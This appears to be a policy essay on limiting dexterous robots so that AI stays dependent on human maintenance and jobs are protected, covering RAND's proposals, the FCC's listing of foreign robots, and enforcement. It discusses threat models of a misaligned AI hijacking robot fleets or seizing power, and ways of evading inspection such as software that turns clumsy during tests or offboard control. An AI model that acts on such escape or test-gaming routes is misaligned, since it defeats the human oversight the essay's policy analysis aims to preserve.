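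Liconti and colleagues tested one robot hand with different numbers of its joints locked, leaving 5 to 16 degrees of freedom. Adding a third finger improved grasping a lot, but adding a fourth and fifth helped little unless the fingers could also spread sideways. The hand needed some of the extra joints to use chopsticks and do a few other tasks, but it was about equally good at unscrewing however many joints were locked. This is another reason to test what a hand can do instead of counting its joints.

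A person controlled the hand throughout, so the scores depend on the operator and the equipment as well as the hand. The same hand scored lower when the operator used a headset that tracked finger movements less accurately than motion-capture gloves. This makes hands harder to compare, but a regulator needs to know what a robot could do after a software update, and a test with a skilled operator could give a rough idea of that. The regulator would have to supply the operator, since a company that wanted a low score could choose an unskilled one.

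Testing a robot only with the software it ships with would be a mistake, because different software can make the same robot much more capable. When Physical Intelligence repeated its training with a model that had not first learned from a large body of robot data, the success rate on Holson's challenges was zero, compared with about half for the original model. A software update could therefore change whether a robot is legally restricted.

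POMDAR might also underrate a capable hand of an unusual size, because its objects fit human-sized hands. It leaves out hammering, pushing and other forceful work that repairs often need. A regulator would also want to add tasks such as routing a flexible cable in a cramped case. China's graded standard for humanoids is another possible starting point. According to Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots*, its four levels, L1 to L4, cover operating ability as well as intelligence and movement. However, a rule based on it would miss capable robots of other shapes.

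The tasks in any test would also go out of date. Holson had to publish harder ones in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover. If the law used the commenter's wording and banned robots that do things "only humans can currently do", a task would drop out of the ban as soon as one robot managed it. The law would instead need a list of tasks fixed on a particular date.

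### RAND's proposals

The most detailed work on which robots to restrict comes from the American research organisation RAND. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about robots being hijacked. A hostile state or a misaligned AI might use a security flaw that many robots share to give them new instructions. The danger would be greater with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, because the robots could then work out for themselves how to carry out the instructions.

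RAND's paper describes threats ranging from a household robot that attacks its owner to an assault on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In the port scenario, robots and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks while driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency services. About a million people live or work nearby. The paper leaves out robots that an enemy country builds for war, and it does not argue for protecting jobs. It mentions maintenance in one sentence, a warning that people able to repair the damage might be scarce if robots had taken over their work. That warning is about lost skills, whereas the argument for keeping AI dependent on human maintenance is about deterring an attack.

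Vermeer and colleagues arrange the remedies in a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design, so that a faulty robot goes somewhere harmless and people monitor dangerous operations. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest uses or combinations of features.

They also borrow a principle from cybersecurity called least functionality, under which a robot gets only the hardware and software its task requires. A robot has arms only if it needs to handle objects, and it has no more joints, speed, force or computing power than its job demands. Anyone who wants to add an ability has to justify it to the regulator. They reason that a hijacker can do much less with a robot vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid.

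A least-functionality rule would discourage general-purpose robots, which would help somewhat to keep AI dependent on people. But a company that wanted a robot to maintain a data centre could justify giving it highly dexterous hands, because the task requires them. To keep AI dependent on human maintenance, a regulator would also have to forbid the use of robots for that task.

Vermeer and colleagues think most limits should depend on context. A vacuuming robot is usually fine in a home or office, may need extra rules on a military base, and should be kept out of command centres and the Oval Office. They would ban armed, generally capable robots run by AGI in every civilian setting. They say unarmed robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing for AGI might need a ban in some sensitive places or careful regulation elsewhere. Restricting robots is difficult because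 the abilities a hijacker wants are the ones that make a robot useful. They found few, if any, combinations of abilities that could be restricted without economic cost, and they doubt that inspectors could check large numbers of robots.

A rule that applies only to robots with all three abilities is easy to avoid, because a company can leave one out. For example, a repair robot that slides along a rail between server racks may not count as mobile. Onboard computing matters for hijacking, because a robot that carries its own AI can continue an attack after people cut the network. It matters much less for keeping AI dependent on human maintenance, because a robot repairing a data centre can use the data centre's computers.

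RAND's paper also offers nine narrower rules for mobile robots:

- Keep AGI out of the software that controls robots, and use narrower AI for navigation and tasks.
- Stop AGI from writing or downloading that software unless a person authorises and supervises it.
- Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers.
- Limit speed, range of motion and turning force for some uses, such as the grip of a robot that lifts elderly people.
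- Allow software updates only while the robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station.
- Give authorised people an encrypted link through which they can take control.
- Fit receivers that make robots obey keep-away signals from places such as oil refineries.
- Require a safe-shutdown mode that avoids people first and critical infrastructure second, then takes the robot somewhere to await repair.
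- Make robots announce their location and status to people and machines nearby.

Most of these rules would make a sudden mass hijacking harder. Requiring updates by wire would stop an attacker from reprogramming a million robots at once over the air, although an AI that had captured the charging stations could reprogram each robot the next time it plugged in. The rules do much less to keep AI dependent on people. A robot with narrow software could satisfy all nine and still replace servers very well. If officials or company managers helped an AI gain power, they might also be the robots' authorised controllers.

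### Place, purpose and number

A regulator could restrict the work robots do instead of the robots themselves, as the dockers' contract does. A ban on robots repairing data centres, power networks and chip plants would not require a test of dexterity, and the regulator would know most of the sites and their owners.

Robots can move, which weakens such a rule. If hotels and warehouses owned ten million dexterous robots, an AI that seized power could send them to the power stations. A rule based on a robot's stated purpose would have the same problem, because the attraction of a general-purpose robot is that it can change jobs.

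Limiting the number of dexterous robots would give people more time before an AI had enough of them to replace human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. At that rate, a cap of 100,000 instead of a million would give people about three more years, or less if growth sped up. A cap would also let hospitals or disaster teams have some dexterous robots, which a total ban would not.

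The regulator would have to decide what to count. One fast robot can do as much as four slow ones. A stockpile of spare hands could turn crude robots into dexterous ones, so it would help to count hands as well as complete robots. In June 2026 a development area in Beijing launched a service that can give each humanoid robot a unique identity for its full lifecycle, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). A cap would need a similar register that also covers non-humanoid robots.

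The labour argument supports a limit on new robots each year, because workers suffer most when many robots arrive at once. An annual limit would give them time to change jobs even if the total eventually became large, but keeping AI dependent on human maintenance requires a limit on the total, however slowly it grows.

### Who controls the robot

Butler's proposed treaty restricts robots based on their controller. A legal definition could build on *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes AI systems that act in the physical world from older robots that lack their autonomy and reasoning. By that standard, a welding arm that repeats a programmed movement is the older kind of robot, and a humanoid that decides how to tidy a room is embodied AI. Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory testing and certification for embodied AI, not a ban.

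Another reader of Lee's essay suggested restricting how robots are controlled instead of adopting the commenter's ban. Repair robots could be operated only by a person on site, never over the internet, and each operator could run up to ten of them. Police and military robots would need an officer in control. The reader thought this would be safe, because a person remained involved, and still economically viable.

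The commenter on Understanding AI objected that the rule would have to work worldwide despite strong incentives to break it, and that an inspector can recognise human-level dexterity more easily than a hidden wireless connection. The evidence from Physical Intelligence weakens the second objection, because new software can make a simple gripper skilful, and an inspector cannot see that software either. Inspectors would probably need access to the robot's software to enforce either rule.

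If each of the ten robots allowed per operator worked at a quarter of human speed, together they would do the work of two and a half people during the operator's shift, so the site could cut its repair staff by 60%. At human speed, the cut could be 90%. The rule would still serve its purpose of keeping AI dependent on people at every site, but most of the repair workers would lose their jobs.

Human operators could also train robots to work without them. Robots usually learn from recordings of people steering them, as Holson notes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, and a repair site with operators would produce such recordings every day. Once trained on these, the robots might be able to work alone as soon as the law changed or somebody broke it. A ban on using operators' recordings for training would slow this, though companies could still gather data elsewhere.

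### Three rules applied to six machines

The differences are easier to see with specific rules:

- **Shape rule:** nobody may sell a robot with two arms and two legs.
- **Skill rule:** nobody may sell a machine whose hands score above 0.8 on a test like POMDAR with a skilled operator, whoever controls it afterwards.
- **Repair rule:** no robot may repair data centres, power networks or chip plants unless a person on the site controls it.

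The table assumes that both humanoids have hands good enough to pass the test, though hardly any humanoids did in 2026. The last two columns show the treatment each argument supports.

| Machine | Shape rule | Skill rule | Repair rule | Dependence argument | Labour argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands, run by AI | Banned | Banned | Barred from these repairs | Restrict | Restrict |
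| Wheeled base with two grippers, run by AI | Allowed | Depends on its score | Barred from these repairs | Restrict if it can do repairs | Restrict if it replaces workers |
| Factory arm bolted to the floor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since it does no repairs | Allow, except perhaps in AI's supply chain | Restrict if it replaces workers |
| Humanoid teleoperated from another city | Banned | Banned | Barred from these repairs | Restrict | Allow if the operator's job is worth keeping |
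| Surgical robot steered by a surgeon | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allow | Allow |
| Prosthetic hand | Allowed | Banned if it scores well | Allowed | Allow | Allow |

The shape rule serves neither argument well, because it allows the wheeled robot no matter how skilful it becomes. The skill rule would probably allow the surgical robot, but only because its tiny instruments do not fit the test objects. It could also ban a good prosthetic hand, so it would need an exemption for devices that people wear. Unless the exemption limited how many hands each patient could buy, a company might use it to get hands for its robots.

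The repair rule serves the dependence argument most directly and interferes least with other work. It needs to be combined with the skill rule or a cap on numbers, because otherwise dexterous robots could accumulate in jobs other than repair. The skill rule is the best of the three for the labour argument, since it covers hotels, building sites and hospitals as well as power stations. But it still allows factory arms, and the American evidence on job losses comes from ordinary industrial robots of that kind. A union might do better by negotiating a rule for each occupation with employers.

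The two arguments conflict most over the teleoperated humanoid. It keeps a person in work, so someone who cares only about jobs could accept it, perhaps only if the operator lived in the same country and earned a decent wage. Someone who cares about keeping AI dependent on humans has to treat it almost like a humanoid run by AI, because an AI that took over the operator's connection would control the same body and hands.

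## Robot laws adopted or proposed by governments

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices", a legally defined category, to its Covered List of equipment judged a national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone may import, market or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. This is the closest rule in force to a ban on capable robots, but its purpose is to protect national security, not to slow automation or keep AI dependent on human maintenance.

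### Why the US listed foreign robots

A group of agencies brought together by the White House chose the robots. It sent its determination on 27 July, and the FCC acted the next day. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) explains that under a 2019 law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, the commission can change the list only when national security authorities direct it to, and must then do so.

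The agencies gave two reasons. If the country relied on foreign robots, a halt in supply could disrupt the economy and national defence, and hackers or foreign governments could use networked robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer" the machines. A law firm's summary, K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), lists the incidents the agencies cited. A flaw found in early 2026 gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of home robots. In September 2025 an exploit, reportedly affecting Unitree's robots, let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby, which raised the prospect of a self-spreading "humanoid botnet". An April 2025 report described a possible built-in backdoor in foreign robot dogs.

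These incidents are small versions of the mass hijacking that RAND's researchers worry about. But the rule applies to robots based on where they come from, and it sets no security standard for robots built in America, which hackers can also attack.

### What counts as an advanced robotic device

According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a covered robot is a mechanical mobile device that meets four conditions:

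1. It can travel, navigate, avoid obstacles or otherwise move on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
4. It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

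The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, connected road vehicles, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, underwater vehicles and medical devices. Drones have their own entry on the Covered List, and the Commerce Department has a separate rule for connected vehicles.

None of the conditions mentions hands, grip or manual skill. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers count if they meet the conditions. A fixed warehouse arm like Amazon's Vulcan does not count, however skilful it is. The same arm on wheels would count, because the definition includes arms with mobile bases, according to *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, an article in the newsletter Policy Gradients. The exclusion for rail vehicles was presumably meant for trains, but the owner of a data centre might argue that it also covers a repair robot mounted on a rail.

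The definition suits the dependence argument well in one respect. It treats a robot that a person steers remotely the same as one run by AI, so nobody can avoid the rule by hiring a remote operator.

### What counts as foreign

The FCC rule treats a robot as foreign-produced unless it passes a test from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. The manufacturer must build the robot in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that parts from allied countries count as foreign.

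The test does not depend on the company's nationality. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that an American firm that builds its robots in Canada or Japan falls under the ban, while a foreign firm that builds in the United States may not. Still, lawyers widely understand the recent listings as aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

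Sidley also points out that the rule does not list components separately, so a company can import robot hands on their own. The hands affect whether a robot can be sold only through their cost, not through how well they work. Suppose an American-built humanoid contains $10,000 of components, all American except a $3,000 pair of Chinese hands. Its domestic share is 70%, so the maker can sell it until the end of 2028, but not after that unless it finds cheaper hands or an American supplier.

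### Approved models and exemptions

The ban applies only to new models. Companies may still import and sell any model the FCC approved before 28 July, and owners may keep using the robots they have. The ban also does not affect federal government purchases.

FCC rules normally forbid any modification to approved equipment on the Covered List, even a security patch. The FCC (2026) therefore issued a waiver on the same day for software updates that keep approved robots working, such as ones that fix vulnerabilities. The waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029 and does not cover hardware changes.

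A new foreign model needs a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, the current name of the US defence department. According to Sidley, applicants must disclose their ownership, their suppliers and the origin of the robot's design and software. They must also present a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for new hiring, factory space and investment, and report on it every quarter. The department can withdraw its approval and bar a company from reapplying, and its decisions are final. It accepts applications only until 1 January 2028.

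### Changes since July

The FCC has had to explain the definition but has not changed it. In early August, the law firm K&L Gates thought that the rule might not cover automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that follow set paths in warehouses. On 20 August, the FCC updated its guidance to say that these vehicles may be covered because they too operate at a distance from a human supervisor.

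That was a problem for the chipmaker Intel, which has used guided vehicles to move materials around its American plants for more than 20 years. Intel was unsure whether the rule applied to its vehicles, but worried that they would stop receiving equipment updates and that chip production would suffer, according to Hess (2026), in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*. It petitioned the FCC for a waiver on 16 October. EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) reports that Intel had found no proven American alternative and expected replacement to take years. On 22 October the FCC gave Intel one year to keep using, servicing and modifying the vehicles named in its petition. It did so to prevent "potential disruptions" to the supply of chipmaking services in the United States, as quoted in Reuters' *FCC grants Intel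 waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026).

The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* says this was the first time the FCC had allowed hardware changes to an already approved robot, and expects more waivers while the commission works on permanent rules. Under the argument for keeping AI dependent on people, chip plants are among the places that need the strictest limits on robots, yet a chipmaker got the first exemption. Intel's carts only move materials, so the waiver does little to make AI self-sufficient. But it suggests that once a plant relies on a machine, a government will hesitate to take it away, so a limit on repair robots would be much easier to impose before chipmakers start using them.

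### Why the rule serves neither aim

The determination begins by citing the administration's AI Action Plan, which treats robotics as essential to national security. The exemptions reward companies for building robot factories in America. Policy Gradients, which welcomes the rule, calls the result "a protected commercial market" for American manufacturers. A dexterous humanoid that passes the domestic-content test can go on sale like any other electronic product.

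An American robot that can replace a failed server makes AI just as independent of technicians as a Chinese one does. A warehouse worker who loses a job to a robot is no better off if the robot is American. The rule may create some jobs in robot factories, but the labour argument is about the much larger number of people whose work the robots would do.

As a side effect, the rule could slow the arrival of dexterous robots for a few years, because most humanoids come from China and American ones generally cost more. That would help both causes a little. Over a longer period, the rule would probably work against them, since a protected robot industry would have more money and employees to oppose a later ban.

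### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had been working on narrower measures before the FCC acted. In March 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, which went to the Senate's homeland security committee. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the House version on 2 April, and it went to the oversight committee. The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, made by "foreign entities of concern". In a press release from Cotton's office, Stefanik says the country must "promote and propel America's robotics superiority".

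A similar amendment reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. It would ban federal purchases of ground robots that certain foreign entities make or assemble, but would allow exceptions for several departments, including Defense and Homeland Security.

The *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, or GUARD Act, would cover more than government purchases. It would require security agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries designated as adversaries. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026) reports that any product not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, introduced the bill on 3 June with Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

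Part of the GUARD Act was included in the annual defence policy bill, which the House had passed by 23 July. Section 163 would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). It would not restrict commercial sales. Five days after Chen's article appeared, the FCC restricted commercial sales of more kinds of robot, from every foreign country. The agencies had achieved most of the GUARD Act's aims without waiting for Congress to vote on it.

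Moolenaar comes closest to the labour argument when he calls Chinese robots a threat to "American workers". However, he then complains that subsidised Chinese firms could bankrupt American robot makers, so he seems to mean the workers who build robots. He does not object to American robots replacing anyone.

### China's proposed ethics standard

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is regulating how humanoids treat their users. On 2 December 2026 it proposed nine mandatory national standards, with a comment period from 3 to 9 December. Eight deal with matters such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording. The ninth covers ethics, and Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, describes what it would require:

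- A humanoid must make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- Users must be able to turn off its emotional mode with one touch, and must agree before any intimate physical contact.
- It must not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it.
- It must encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits, and all its data must be erased when it is scrapped.
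- It must carry a tamper-proof identifier, so that officials can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.

The standard is meant for robots that work closely with people, such as in childcare and elder care. It covers humanoids because people form attachments to machines that look and talk like them. A humanoid could meet every requirement and still replace a nurse or a power-line worker. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard, and they would be unlikely to help draft a limit on what their robots' hands can do.

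### Laws that keep a person in the job

None of these American and Chinese measures limits robots in order to protect jobs or keep AI dependent on people. The dockers' contract does protect jobs, but it is a private agreement that binds only the ports and the union.

In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained person on board any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, backed the bill to protect jobs as well as safety, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill resembled the rule that a person on site must control every repair robot, because it would have required a human presence without banning the machine. Compliance would have been easy to check, since a police officer can see whether anyone is in the cab.

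### Legal tools that a dexterity limit could borrow

An American government that accepted the dependence argument might not need a new law. The FCC has to list a type of communications equipment once security agencies determine that it is an unacceptable risk, so the agencies could try to get dexterous robots from every country, including the United States, listed. Because the law is about communications equipment, it would be a weak basis for restricting a robot that works without a network. It would not support restrictions meant to protect jobs, because losing a job to a robot is not the kind of security risk the law describes. A later government could also reverse the listing quickly. In August the FCC narrowed its entry for power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, less than a month after creating it.

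Requiring approval before sale lets a regulator block a new model before any customer owns one. But a large technology company could build robots for its own data centres and never sell them, so a dexterity limit would have to cover use as well as sale.

The domestic-content test shows how a regulator could handle a property that is not visible on the robot. Manufacturers must calculate the figure themselves and certify that their product is not covered. A dexterity law could similarly require them to run a standard test of manual skill and certify the score.

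The FCC's default ban on modifying listed equipment is also useful for limiting dexterity, because a software update can make a clumsy robot skilful. But the FCC had to suspend the ban for software on the day it listed robots, because robots that cannot receive security patches are easier to hijack. The suspension covers updates that keep a robot working, and it is unclear whether it also covers an update that teaches the robot to wire a server. A dexterity law would need to explicitly distinguish these two kinds of update, perhaps by requiring a new test whenever an update adds manual skills.

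Two kinds of rule would make it harder to import a crude robot and a pair of dexterous hands separately and then put them together. One is a rule on components, which could be written to cover hands. Since 13 October the FCC has refused to approve certain products if they contain chips or similar components from listed companies such as Huawei, and *Covered List Roundup* reports that the agency soon blocked two products over components from a Huawei subsidiary. The other is a broader definition of a robot, like the one in the June amendment in the House, which counts a robot's payload and external controller as parts of the robot.

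Laboratories would probably want an exemption for research. The FCC lets companies import up to 4,000 foreign robots for research and development, and in July it proposed cutting the limit to 40, according to K&L Gates. Forty dexterous robots would be too few to keep a power grid running but enough to develop control software that later worked on millions of robots.

Governments can also choose how quickly a rule takes effect. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles starts with software in model year 2027 and extends to hardware in 2030, which gives carmakers time to adapt. The robot listing took effect immediately but exempted models that were already approved. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the FCC has proposed ending the import and marketing of even those "military-grade" drones it had already approved. If a dexterity limit permanently exempted approved models, companies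 would have a reason to get as many robots approved as possible before it began.

Conditional Approval could also restrict dexterous robots. The Department of War now asks companies to promise more robot production in return for access to the market. A regulator concerned about AI's independence could instead ask a hospital or disaster-response team that wanted dexterous robots to promise that the robots would never do repairs in data centres or power stations, and to report the robots' locations regularly.

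A legislature would need an agency with the power to revise whatever definition it chose. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) shows that the commission had updated its December 2025 entry for drones four times by 21 July 2026, and that the entry now has exceptions for toys and several other groups of drones.

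## Detecting violations and securing compliance

The commenter on Understanding AI who proposed the ban expected human-scale robots to be easier to regulate than software. Anyone can copy a program for almost nothing and hide it on an ordinary computer. A humanoid must be built in a factory, from parts worth $30,000 to $150,000 according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. But inspectors would also have to judge how skilful each machine is, and much of that skill comes from software.

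### What an inspector can see

The commenter preferred banning dexterous robots to requiring that people on site control repair robots, arguing that inspectors could see dexterity more easily than a hidden internet connection. Such a connection is indeed hard to detect, because a radio module can be smaller than a coin and an owner can switch it off before an inspector arrives.

An owner can also hide a robot's dexterity by loading software that makes it clumsy during a test. Volkswagen similarly equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. American researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Inspectors would likewise need to watch robots at work, without warning.

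A robot's skill earns money only when the robot uses it, so somebody usually sees it, whereas a hidden radio can go unused for years. An AI would also need a very large number of robots to manage without people, and that many would be much harder to hide from inspectors than one.

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND have two doubts about bans on robot capabilities, both familiar from the long debate over autonomous weapons. One is that a ban works only if the parties agree that they need it, and most may decide that robots are worth the risk. China's five-year plan to 2030 makes AI-run robots a priority. The labour argument could still gain some support there, though. *Embodied AI: China's ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (2026), a report by the Mercator Institute for China Studies, describes growing worry in China about estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of manufacturing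 jobs. Nearly 300 million migrant workers would be especially exposed. The institute nevertheless expects Beijing to keep backing robots.

RAND also has doubts about verification. Some makers would break the rule outright, law-abiding ones would design robots that met its wording but defeated its purpose, and there might be too many robots to inspect. The research firm IDC forecasts shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). If each test took half a day, testing all of them once would occupy about 1,700 inspectors for a year, and testing a random 5% would occupy about 85. Inspecting that many robots is therefore manageable if their owners have registered them, but unregistered robots are harder to inspect because inspectors have to find them first.

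### Parts

A regulator could act before anyone builds a robot, by controlling its parts. The actuators in a humanoid's joints account for 40–60% of the cost of its parts. McKinsey expects shortages of the precision gears, screws and force sensors that only a few companies make well. The market-research firm Humanoid.guide (2026) estimates shares for the gears, the Mercator Institute for the screws, and the International Energy Agency for the motors' magnets.

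| Part | Who supplies it | Value as a control point |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic drives (compact joint gears) | Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan, about 50%; Chinese makers, about 42% | Useful, though some designs can use other gears |
| Special ball screws for precise positioning | Schaeffler, THK and NSK, 90% of China's supply | Useful while China lacks its own |
| Permanent magnets | China, 94% in 2024 | Strong, but only with China's cooperation |
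| Six-axis force sensors | A few specialists | Limited, since some robots work without them |
| Touch sensors | Many start-ups, with no standard design | Weak |
| Ordinary electric motors | Large suppliers to carmakers and other industries | Very weak |
| Hands | Often the robot maker itself | Weak unless inspectors enter the factory |

A company could evade these controls by ordering gears for a factory arm and putting them in a humanoid, stripping them from used machines, or stockpiling them before the law took effect. A regulator could respond by keeping accounts of parts, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. Suppose gear makers reported selling a million more gears than legal machines would need. Tesla's Optimus has 28 joint actuators in its body, so at one gear per actuator, the extra gears could equip about 36,000 such humanoids.

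Controls on parts would work better for capping the number of robots than for limiting how skilful they are. A pincer gripper needs few scarce parts, yet Physical Intelligence used this type of gripper to complete most of Benjie Holson's household challenges.

No country controls every important part. China supplies the magnets, German and Japanese firms supply the screws, and the American company Nvidia sells the onboard computers and development tools that most major Chinese robot makers use. According to the Mercator Institute, American export controls have not focused on this kind of computer. Restricting it might achieve little, because Unitree's G1 humanoid contains no American components, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026) repeats a claim that Chinese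 suppliers now provide more than 90% of key humanoid parts. That could be true by number of parts even if the most precise ones still came from abroad.

Using a choke point also encourages other countries to find alternatives. China restricted exports of several rare earths, and magnets containing them, in April 2025. That October it extended the controls to foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, then postponed enforcement until 10 November 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a research unit of the Bank of Finland. The G7 countries now want no single outside country to control more than 60% of supply by 2030. The IEA estimates that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 and could fall to 70% by 2035, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. A ban that relied on scarce parts would probably weaken in the same way.

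### Assembly, import and sale

The common claim that Chinese companies make about 85% of the world's humanoids is sound for 2025. Chan (2026) traces the figure to the bank Barclays in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*. The Mercator Institute's estimate for the same year is about 90%, or 12,800 robots.

That figure for Chinese makers' share of shipments is probably too low for 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports one firm's count of shipments in the first half of the year. The same firm found that customers in China accounted for more than 85% of demand, which is easy to confuse with the makers' share. Counterpoint Research gives the five largest makers, all Chinese, a combined share of 86%, so the total for Chinese makers must be at least that.

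Two lower figures seem to measure something else. TechNode reports IDC's estimate that China accounted for 77.9% of shipments, but Koetsier's article, which gives the same growth rate and world total, puts China's market share at 95%. The most likely explanation is that 77.9% is the share of robots sold in China. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecasts that China will account for nearly 70% of production over the whole of 2026, perhaps because TrendForce expects American factories to produce more.

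Assembly is even more concentrated than the national figures suggest. According to a count reported by TechRepublic, AGIBOT shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree about 5,900, together three-quarters of the world total. Inspectors at these two companies could see most of the world's production, if the Chinese government let them in. They would have to visit often, because AGIBOT built its 15,000th robot less than three months after its 10,000th. At that rate, a quarterly inspection could miss 5,000 machines.

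The smaller makers would be harder to watch. China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers and 330 models in 2025, according to its industry ministry. A regulator could test one robot of each model, but a maker might submit a robot with poor hands and fit better hands later. If a ban drove the two leaders out of the business, their engineers and suppliers could move to companies that inspectors knew less about.

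Customs officers can check imports, and a complete humanoid is easy to recognize. Since January 2026, China has had separate tariff codes for "intelligent biomimetic" robots and cleaning robots. It introduced them to speed up exports, but they would also help other governments count the robots entering their countries. A smuggler could still ship hands and bodies separately, describe the robot as a factory machine, or send it through a third country. Border checks would also miss robots built domestically.

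Ordinary regulators can police sales most easily because they can refuse to approve a product, as the United States does with foreign robots through its Covered List. A maker could get around this by keeping its robots and selling their work, or by selling hands as spare parts. But robots wear out, and repeated orders for replacement fingers would give the regulator a reason to inspect an owner whose robot is supposed to have no fingers.

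### Workplaces

Once a robot is at work, its owner controls it, and there may be millions of owners, so inspectors could not hope to check every hotel laundry. Data centres, power stations and chip plants would be easier to check because there are fewer of them and most already have fences, guards and entry records. Chan reports that China's 2025 humanoid orders were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in all, and that state-owned companies placed many of them, for places such as power plants and data centres or for entertainment. Companies are therefore already ordering humanoids for the places that matter most to the dependence argument, though most humanoids are still too clumsy to do repairs there.

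An inspector could compare the repairs at a site with the hours its technicians spent there. If a data centre replaced 400 power supplies in a month and door records showed only two people visiting for a day, robots probably did the work. A company could falsify the records, but it would need its staff to keep quiet.

Those staff would be the best source of information, especially if the robots threatened their jobs. The dockers' contract relies on workers in this way, since union members can see a forbidden crane and the union can call in an outside auditor. This works less well as automation spreads, because a heavily automated plant has few people left to report violations. A law could therefore require some human technicians at every site, even where they weren't needed for repairs.

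### Software updates

The control software in many newer robots is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands many times a second. Suppose a company sells a laundry robot with two simple grippers, which is allowed because it fails the legal test for dexterity. The company then trains a better network on recordings from other robots and sends it to every customer overnight. The same grippers can now thread a cable through a server. The robot's joints, serial number and customs code are unchanged, so an inspector who checked only the hardware would miss the upgrade.

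An improvement this large is plausible only if control is what limits the robot, since software cannot strengthen a weak hand or make a wide gripper fit a narrow gap. Even if a skilled operator controlled the robot during the test, later software might do better, so the regulator would need to leave a margin for improvement. That margin would mean banning some robots that never became dexterous.

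Makers tightly control their robots' built-in software, according to McKinsey, so regulating software would mean supervising about as many companies as regulating assembly. The law could require new tests after major updates and make robots reject software without an official digital signature, a code that proves who issued it. An owner might bypass this check, as people do with phones, and install a network from someone else. Stanford's OpenVLA, for instance, is free to download, and TrendForce notes that China encourages its robot industry to share technology through open-source projects.

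The software could run outside the robot, in a data centre that receives the robot's camera pictures and sends back motor commands. An inspector who copied everything on board would then find only a program for relaying messages. To rule this out, the inspector would have to look for a hidden wireless connection, the same task that the commenter thought made the rival rule unenforceable. The commenter's claim therefore holds for counting robots, but only partly for measuring what they can do.

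### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose an illegal robot saves its owner $60,000 a year after all its costs, and the owner has a 10% chance of being caught each year. A fine of $100,000 has an expected cost of $10,000 a year, so breaking the law still pays. The expected penalty matches the gain when:

Fine × 10% = $60,000, so fine = $600,000

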